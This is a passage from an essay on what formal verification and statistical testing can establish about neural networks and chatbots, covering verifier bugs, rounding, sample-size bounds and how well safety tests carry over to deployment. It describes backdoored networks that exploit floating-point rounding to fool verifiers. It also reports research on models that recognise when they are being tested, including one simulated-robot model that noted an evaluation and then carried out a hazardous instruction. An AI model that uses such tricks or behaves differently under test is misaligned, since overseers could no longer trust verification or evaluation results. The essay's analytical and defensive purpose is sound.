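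Proving that a container is secure establishes nothing about the network inside it. Replacing the network with verified code would allow proofs about what runs inside, but only for jobs that someone can specify. Sorting a list has an exact specification, and avoiding a collision has useful partial ones. Nobody has a specification for a helpful and harmless reply, so Wadhwa and colleagues had to use a trained classifier as their check.

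## What does a formal proof still take on trust?

Suppose a verifier prints "proved" for the stop-sign classifier. To conclude that a car will keep recognising the sign, an engineer needs three more premises: the specification captures what matters on the road, the network running in the car computes what its mathematical model computes, and the verifier has no bug that affected this verdict. These premises rest on tests, inspection and experience with similar tools, not on the proof, so new evidence could overturn the conclusion about the car even if the proof is flawless.

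### Does the specification capture what matters?

Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 verification competition, in which one set of problems concerned two small networks that classify sentences. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. Their input is a list of 30 numbers for each sentence, not the words themselves. The proposers computed these numbers with a separate language model called Sentence-BERT.

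To write a specification, the researchers took a sentence and generated variants with the same meaning by changing letters, changing words, or having a language model rephrase it. Each variant is represented by a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and the researchers drew the smallest box containing all of these points. The network meets the specification if it gives every point in the box the right label.

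Two tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. But a wording that the proposers didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Not every counterexample is worrying either, since nearly all the points in a box correspond to no sentence. The proofs also don't cover Sentence-BERT, much as BEAVER's bounds don't cover the reliability of the classifier that judges the replies.

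A formal proof assumes that its model and specification are accurate, and this assumption matters more as proofs become easier to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, think this is an excellent way to find bugs but don't think it shows that the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to the model and specification it starts from. If an AI writes those too, somebody still has to compare them with the real program and its purpose.

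### Does the running network match the model?

Most verifiers reason about a network that computes with real numbers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ but not the next whole number. Adding 1 therefore changes nothing, and the order of a sum affects the answer:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

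Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order on different hardware, or from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues used this to build backdoored networks that detect the order or precision of the additions and change their classifications in a chosen environment, whatever the input. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still compute something different from the model the verifier checked.

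Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated how much rounding matters with and without an attacker. The target was a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, had proved correct. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own work involves no rounding. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of the top label over a rival on input $x$, and let $L$ be an upper limit on how much that lead can change per unit of change in the input. No change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can overturn the label if

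$$m(x) > L\varepsilon$$

for every rival. For example, if the lead is 5, $L$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 3.

Murray found false certificates on three ordinarily trained image classifiers, but only for changes between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in size. A search of the certified test images found none at the standard sizes, such as 0.3 for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

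Murray then modified the digit network as an attacker might, by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases many of the small differences the network uses. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that got a different label. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network yielded 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total, and the search may have missed others in both networks.

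Rounding is probably a minor concern at the usual values of $\varepsilon$ for a network that a developer trained in the ordinary way, but it is a serious one for a network supplied by a stranger. Verifiers also usually analyse an exported copy of the network, which may not match the original. Some export tools record only the operations from a single run, so the copy can lack branches that the original would take on other inputs.

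Rounding also complicates the competition's rules for counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that overstepped the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another was credited with refuting. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted against any tool that had reported a proof. If the output violated the property only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample got its points, but no other tool lost any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on other software.

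### Does the verifier have bugs?

A false claim of proof is hard to detect when nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The same set was in use in 2026, and no tool found a counterexample on it to any property that ACT reported as proved. The other tools' results therefore can't settle whether ACT's proofs are sound.

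Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by planting counterexamples in networks during training. For each one, they picked a random input and a second point near the edge of the allowed region around it. They trained the network to mislabel the second point by only a tiny margin, because a large margin would make the counterexample easier to find. They also trained it to label everything else in the region correctly, using the worst inputs that an automated attack had found over the last 300 rounds of training.

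They then attacked each finished network much harder, with 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and discarded any planted counterexample that these attacks found. This left 206 planted counterexamples across 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network labels correctly. They also included cases without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

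Three established verifiers reported proofs of properties that Zhou and colleagues knew to be false:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. Both tools used a library that assumed the patches never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers fixed the error with the help of the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.
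- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" every false property of one network with smooth activation functions, and 90% and 100% of those of two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside optimisation program, but the cause remained unknown. The 2024 version did not make the first error and no longer supported vision transformers.

The pooling bug also shows that agreement between tools, a common reason for trusting a verdict, can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed because they shared the faulty code.

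The 2026 competition's error counts combine incorrect answers with missing counterexamples. The table covers the main track.

| Tool | Problems solved | Answers penalised | Where the penalties arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 sets, mostly the sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54), three other sets (4) |
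| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | Logic puzzles |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distorted digits (7), aircraft networks (3) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | Logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | |

These numbers are a poor guide to how often each tool issues false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, which may explain most of its total. For SobolBox, the numbers may instead miss false proofs. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", but the organisers credited it with 204 proofs because no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

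### Why trust a verifier that an AI wrote?

Claude Code wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, which received no penalties. Its 1,161 counterexamples need little trust because the organisers checked each one by running the network. Its 1,947 proofs are harder to assess. No tool refuted any of them, but SobolBox's record shows that this can be weak evidence that proofs are correct.

Two problem sets provide better evidence. The first has 100 logic puzzles with known answers, half "proved" and half "refuted", and Vibecheck got all of them right. The second is a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems, on which Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and reported 14 proofs. Four other tools, including α,β-CROWN, also each reported 14 proofs.

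All this is inductive evidence about a program, the same kind that supports trust in α,β-CROWN. People wrote α,β-CROWN over several years and it still had the pooling bug, so human authorship doesn't guarantee correctness. But α,β-CROWN has a longer record than Vibecheck, and there is published mathematics behind its main algorithms. Vibecheck's developers describe its branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new", so proofs about older algorithms may not cover it. Vibecheck's clean record is a good reason to believe its verdicts on networks like those in the competition, but a much weaker one when a network has an unfamiliar kind of layer or was designed to fool it.

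### A certificate for GPT-2

A method can also rely on sampling inside the proof itself. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified properties of GPT-2, an early language model, in its version with 124 million parameters. They shift the numbers that represent a text's tokens by up to $\varepsilon$ and bound the effect on the network. For the deeper layers they approximate everything before a given layer by a linear function:

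$$f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0) + J\delta + r(\delta)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text, $\delta$ is the shift, $J$ holds the rates of change at $x_0$, and $r(\delta)$ is the error of the approximation. The certificate is valid only if it allows for the largest error that any permitted shift can cause.

Zhang and colleagues have a formula that guarantees an upper bound on this error, but the bound is very loose. On a small test network, it was at least 75 times as large as an estimate from sampled shifts. They therefore use the sampled estimate multiplied by a safety factor, which is 2.0 when they verify GPT-2 end to end. At one value of $\varepsilon$, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2.0 cut the certified share from 54% to 40%.

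They nevertheless write that "all certified results are sound". The results that use the sampled estimate are not sound in the usual sense, because sampling can miss the worst shift and no theorem shows that doubling the estimate makes up for it. About a quarter of the certificates at that value of $\varepsilon$ depended on whether the factor was 1.5 or 2.0, and the mathematics does not rule out needing a factor of 3.0.

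The researchers calibrated the factor against difficult cases, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This makes the certificates credible as estimates. But heavy attacks also missed the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the certificates are correct.

Some of the paper's other results do not use the sampled estimate. For example, earlier researchers had given two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer the same role, noticing a repeated name. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, Zhang and colleagues certified on all 60 test prompts that one head keeps its main focus, but they could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. Looking at the original prompts alone would not reveal this difference in what can be proved about the two heads.

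Even a perfect certificate of this kind would cover little of what users type. Values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the original is the only actual text among the infinitely many points in the certified region.

### An older dispute about proofs and programs

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before anyone verified neural networks. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis held that mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, use the result in other work, and find mistakes along the way. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for this. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line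 proof and the message "VERIFIED". They saw little reason to believe such a proof, since nobody would read it.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), which would stand even if everybody read the proof. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but people can learn only from experience whether a physical machine behaves as the algorithm prescribes. A proof about a program therefore shows only that if the machine works as the model describes, the program will do what the specification requires.

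The recent evidence supports both objections to some extent. Murray's attack fits Fetzer's objection, since the certifier's reasoning was valid but relied on a false premise about the computer's arithmetic. The pooling bug fits the 1979 objection, as does its repair, in which outsiders built a test, shared their cases and helped the developers find the fault. Verifiers entered in competitions get some of the scrutiny that mathematicians give each other's theorems.

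### Shrinking what has to be trusted

The usual reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis is that nobody has to read a long proof if a short program can check it. Suppose a verifier has to show that no input satisfies all of these conditions:

$$x + y \le 1, \qquad x \ge 0.7, \qquad y \ge 0.7.$$

Adding the last two gives $x + y \ge 1.4$, which contradicts the first. A proof log only has to record which conditions to add and what to multiply each by. For a ReLU network, the log can list the cases the verifier split the problem into and give such a contradiction for each one. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole problem and checks the arithmetic. A bug in the search can waste time, but a correct checker will still reject any false proof that results.

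Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, went further and proved that their checker is sound. Imandra is a programming language with its own theorem prover. TorchLean's *Verification*, part of the guide to a Lean project for neural networks, describes a similar division of labour, in which outside tools may search for a certificate by any method, but Lean must check the result before it counts as a theorem. The verification competition doesn't yet require proof logs, though its organisers name them as a long-term goal. If Vibecheck had to produce them, its authorship would matter far less.

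Another approach is to verify the certifier's own code. Tobler and colleagues did this after finding serious bugs in an earlier certifier. In one experiment, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The old certifier then calculated far too small a value of $L$ and reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks that code meets its specification. The new certifier excludes these errors, but it assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, and Murray's attack exploits that assumption.

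Murray's own certifier closes that gap by also bounding how far rounding can move the outputs for every input in the certified region. It rejects all the certificates that the attack had refuted. Its underlying theory is proved in Rocq, another proof checker. AI tools helped develop that proof, and Murray audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements, leaving Rocq to check the steps in between. AI tools also wrote the certifier that actually runs, a separate Python program that no one has verified.

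The theory assumes the computer follows the standard rounding rules. Some systems replace extremely small numbers with zero instead. Murray extends the theory to cover these systems, but Rocq has not checked the extension, and someone still has to find out which rule the deployed computer follows.

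## What does passing a statistical test show?

Developers usually sample a chatbot's replies because they have no specification of a harmless reply to verify them against. Suppose a developer runs the chatbot on 10,000 requests picked at random from those that users send, and a judge finds no dangerous replies. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would have made this result very unlikely.

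Let $p$ be the probability that a random request gets a dangerous reply. If the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually reject any value of $p$ that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

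The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand clean trials give an upper limit of 3/10,000, or 0.03%. To claim that fewer than one request in a million gets a dangerous reply, a developer needs about 3 million clean trials, or 4.6 million at 99% confidence. If the judge finds a single failure among 3 million, the 95% limit rises to about 1.6 in a million, and the developer can no longer make the claim.

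### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is how often the method works, not how likely a particular chatbot is to meet the limit. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 chatbots with 3,000 requests each, and all of them have a failure rate of 0.1%. About 50 will pass without a failure. The developer will conclude that each of these has a rate below 0.0998%, and will be narrowly wrong all 50 times. The 95% figure is still correct, because only 5% of the tests led to a false conclusion.

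To say how likely a chatbot that passed the test is to be good enough, the developer would also need to know how likely that was before the test.

### Repeated runs are not new trials

A developer could reach 3 million trials by running 1,000 requests 3,000 times each. But if a few requests nearly always get a dangerous reply and the rest almost never do, the repeats add very little information. The sample is then effectively 1,000 requests, so the upper limit is 0.3%.

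*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how failures cluster. It used 544 questions based on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The paper used these results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each variant in a family four times. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure.

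The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single runs. If every run had failed independently with the same probability, it would have got all 16 answers right for only 70% of the families. It did so for 92.4%, because its failures were concentrated on a few questions. It failed at least one of its four runs on 2.5% of the questions, and all four on 2.1%. Failures on different questions in the same family were much closer to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon got every answer right for 80.5% of the families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four variants had been independent.

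These scores don't estimate how often users see such errors, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

A system can also fail several questions for the same reason. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. An agent built on the model GLM 5.3 solved 26 without web access but only 21 with it, largely because in the run with web access it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

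### Judges that miss failures

Suppose the judge notices only a share $s$ of the dangerous replies. The test then bounds the rate of failures that the judge notices, which is $sp$, so the limit on the true rate is

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

If the judge catches only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. Ten thousand trials with no detected failures then give a limit of 0.06%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 6 million such trials.

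The developer also has to estimate $s$, for example by mixing 100 known dangerous replies into the test. If the judge catches 50 of them, the 95% lower limit on $s$ is about 41%, which raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.4. Each of the two limits may be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined conclusion may be wrong up to 10% of the time. If the planted replies are easier to spot than real ones, even 41% is too high. For a kind of failure that the judge never recognises, $s$ is zero, and no number of trials gives a limit on how often it happens.

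The physics test shows that an answer key can be wrong even when experts write it. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The agent's answers were right once the experts had corrected these errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations among leading physics benchmarks.

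Errors of this kind make a model look worse than it is, and people tend to find them because they check again when the model and the answer key disagree. If the model makes the same mistake as the answer key, nobody has a reason to check, and these unnoticed failures matter most for a safety claim.

The same asymmetry affects checks on AI judges. Kelly and colleagues used one language model to grade the answers and another to review those marked wrong, and the reviewer flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. A review of rejected answers cannot find wrong answers that the judge accepted. Careful preparation helps with both kinds of error. Before the final runs, the researchers discarded 115 of 251 families of questions because of ambiguous wording, faulty variants, inaccurate answers or problems with the automatic grading.

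Every false alarm also has to be reviewed before anyone can declare the test clean. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials.

### When users send different requests

The limit applies to the distribution $D$ that the developer sampled. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that request $x$ gets a dangerous reply, and suppose that in deployment no request is more than $k$ times as likely as it was in the test. Then the failure rate in deployment is

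$$p' = \sum_x D'(x)\,f(x) \;\le\; k \sum_x D(x)\,f(x) = k\,p,$$

where $D'$ is the distribution of requests in deployment. The limit becomes $3k/n$.

For example, suppose one test request in 1,000 concerns chemistry, but the developer then sells the chatbot to laboratories, where one request in 50 does. If the mix of questions within chemistry stays the same, $k$ is 20, and a test that supported a limit of one in a million now supports only a limit of 20 in a million. The failure rate would rise twentyfold only if every failure were about chemistry. If users send requests that had no chance of appearing in the test, $k$ is infinite and the test supports no limit.

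Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they couldn't use tests in one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another. Sifakis similarly argues that ten billion simulated miles are not evidence that a car is safe unless somebody shows how they correspond to real roads, weather and traffic.

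The settings used in testing also have to match those used in deployment. If a developer tests a model at its highest setting and sells it at a lower one, the test result is for a different system from the one sold. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, the share of families it got completely right fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

Even if the test data perfectly match last month's requests, applying the result to next month assumes that the requests will be similar. Justifying that assumption is a small instance of what philosophers call the problem of induction.

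### Models that recognise tests

Requests that look realistic to people may still look like a test to the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

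This measures what models can do when asked directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined activations in six models. In all six, a simple classifier could distinguish prompts written for tests from deployment prompts more accurately than chance.

There is less agreement about whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal sense of being tested, or its written reasoning about it. In some, safety-relevant behaviour changed, in different directions for different models. In another, the effects were small at most. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the rest.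 This doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the model safer, because the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model wrote that the scene was a simulated evaluation and that the "correct" response might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

If recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, it breaks the assumption that the test and deployment distributions match in every respect that influences the reply. Adding trials doesn't help, because three million requests that the model recognises as tests give a limit only for requests of that kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* both report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested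 so often that the results were unreliable.

One way to make a test seem less like a test is to take real conversations and have the model under test rewrite the last few messages. Li and colleagues found that even after a model had regenerated the last nine messages, which model took part in the original conversation still explained roughly a tenth of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Sampling actual traffic during a limited release avoids this problem, but then any dangerous replies go to real users.

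### Using the same test twice

Suppose the chatbot fails on five of the 10,000 requests. The developer trains it to handle those five, runs the same test again, and finds no failures. The limit of 0.03% no longer applies, because the developer used the test requests to develop the new version. In the extreme case, a program that stored a harmless reply to each of the 10,000 requests would pass every time, even if it failed on every other request.

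Fresh requests solve this problem but leave a smaller one, since a developer who tests many versions may see one pass by luck. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 0.03%, and tests each on its own random sample of 10,000 requests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A developer who releases whichever version passes will often release one that is no better than the rest. To keep the overall risk of error at 5%, each test can have only a 0.25% risk. This raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $6/n$, so each version needs about twice as many requests to establish the same limit.

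Repairs also change the system. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much damage it could do. They thought the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The problem is worse for neural networks, because training to correct one reply can adjust every weight and affect replies to unrelated requests.

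Test designers protect their questions for similar reasons. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the questions, but a private test still loses value if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose between versions of a system.

### How much reliability can testing establish?

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic limit on testing software that lives depend on. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

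Such a strict requirement is reasonable because small risks add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That estimate covers a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

Software engineers had hoped to do better by tracking how a program improves as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair, and extended the trend. On that trend, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

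Fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly, because the bugs that cause failures most often show up first. Littlewood and Strigini found that, in one command and control system, the total running time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

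The limit depends on how fast the system runs and how fast people can test it. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take only 16 days for a system that handles one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A chatbot is more like this system than like a flight controller. Its developer can run many copies at once without waiting for users, so three million trials are feasible.

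In that case, the main limit is judging whether the answers are correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about whether the test correctly recognises failures then limit what anyone can claim. On the physics problems, for example, the best agent cost about $2.30 per problem, so 3 million attempts would cost about $7 million. But somebody would also have to produce 3 million correct answers, and a typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day to solve. With 50 problems and one failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 9%, and that assumes the 50 are a random sample of the problems that matter.

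IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but notes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee.

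### Starting from prior evidence

The 1993 calculations treat the program as a sealed box about which nobody knows anything. One reply is that engineers usually know something, and Bayes' rule lets them combine it with the test. Suppose that careful design and inspection justify 90% confidence that a program is perfect. To be conservative, put the remaining 10% on a failure rate of exactly one in a million, which is the hardest rate to detect among those that would make the claim "below one in a million" false. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the program is perfect is

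$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1 - 10^{-6})^n}.$$

This reaches 95% after about 750,000 trials instead of 3 million. The engineers would have needed 2.9 million trials if they had started at 50%, and 5.1 million if they had started at 10%. Prior evidence can therefore increase or reduce the amount of testing needed.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend this way of thinking. What testing can establish depends on the system, the other evidence and how confident people need to be. They say they never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, though other writers had credited them with one. They argue that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults at all, so the probability of perfection is a natural starting point. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based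 Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably play a part, since people can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true.

The 90% may be little more than a guess. Even for formal proof, which looks like a good source for such a figure, Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Some engineers they respected rejected such probabilities altogether because they thought these invited people to deceive themselves.

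It makes sense to ask whether a nuclear protection system is perfect, because it can in principle consist of a few lines of code. Perfection is hardly a serious hypothesis for a language model that picks its words partly at random, because it gives some probability, however small, to a vast number of replies. Its developers would instead have to justify a high prior probability that its failure rate is tiny but not zero, and they have no long record of similar systems to draw on.

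### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

A developer who expects a billion requests and wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion needs about 3 billion trials without a failure, three times as many as the requests expected in deployment. Jones and colleagues tried to avoid such a large test by getting more information from each request.

A reply is either dangerous or not, but the probability of a dangerous reply can be anything from 0 to 1. A request with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous reply will almost certainly pass a single trial, yet it is much more worrying than a request with a one in a trillion chance. For most of their experiments, the researchers chose a particular harmful text and calculated its probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation than drawing thousands of replies.

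They then looked at the worst requests in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for extremes such as record floods, suggests that for large $n$, $-\ln Q(n)$ should often shrink by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 100,000. $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. Continuing the pattern gives about 7 in 100,000 for the worst request in 10,000, and about 1.3 in 1,000 for the worst in a million.

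The researchers plotted the requests so that this pattern became a straight line, fitted the line to the ten highest scores, and extended it. They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were this accurate. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

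In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each request and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts are estimates without a guaranteed error rate, and each relies on ten data points. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of requests would extend the line well beyond where anyone has checked it. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of requests as the testers and do not adapt when an attempt fails. A hidden trigger would probably defeat it, because the risk need not rise gradually from ordinary requests to the one that contains the trigger. (Heuristic arguments would avoid sampling altogether.)

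### Certifying an image by sampling noise

Sampling can also support a universal claim if a theorem connects the two. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a theorem for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method builds a new classifier from any existing one. To label an image, the new classifier adds random noise to every pixel and runs the original classifier on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

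Suppose the original classifier answers "stop sign" for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. If someone alters the photograph slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too, and most of it still overlaps with the old cloud. The vote can therefore change only so much. In the worst case, the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. An alteration of size $d$ then lowers the share of "stop sign" answers to

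$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. "Stop sign" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which holds for every alteration smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, but sampling gives a lower limit. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "stop sign", the zero-failure formula at 99.9% confidence gives $p_A \ge 0.001^{1/10{,}000}$, or 0.9993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is about 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to 1.9. A radius of 1 covers changing a single pixel from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels each.

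The assumptions that are hard to meet when testing chatbots hold here almost by design. The tester generates the noise, so the trials are independent and the distribution is exactly the one in the theorem. Judging each trial only requires comparing two labels.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, the certified share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%. No other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still finds that smoothing handles larger models and datasets than exact verification.

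The certificate applies only to the new classifier, so it would not protect a car that used the original network without the noise. The repeated runs also take a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, although *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten. Researchers usually keep the risk of a false certificate below 0.1%, which *LipNeXt* describes as too high for security-critical uses. At 0.1% per image, there could be about ten false certificates among 10,000 images.

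The method doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that you can change a pixel slightly by adding a little noise, but you can't do the same to a word.

### Universal claims and statistical ones

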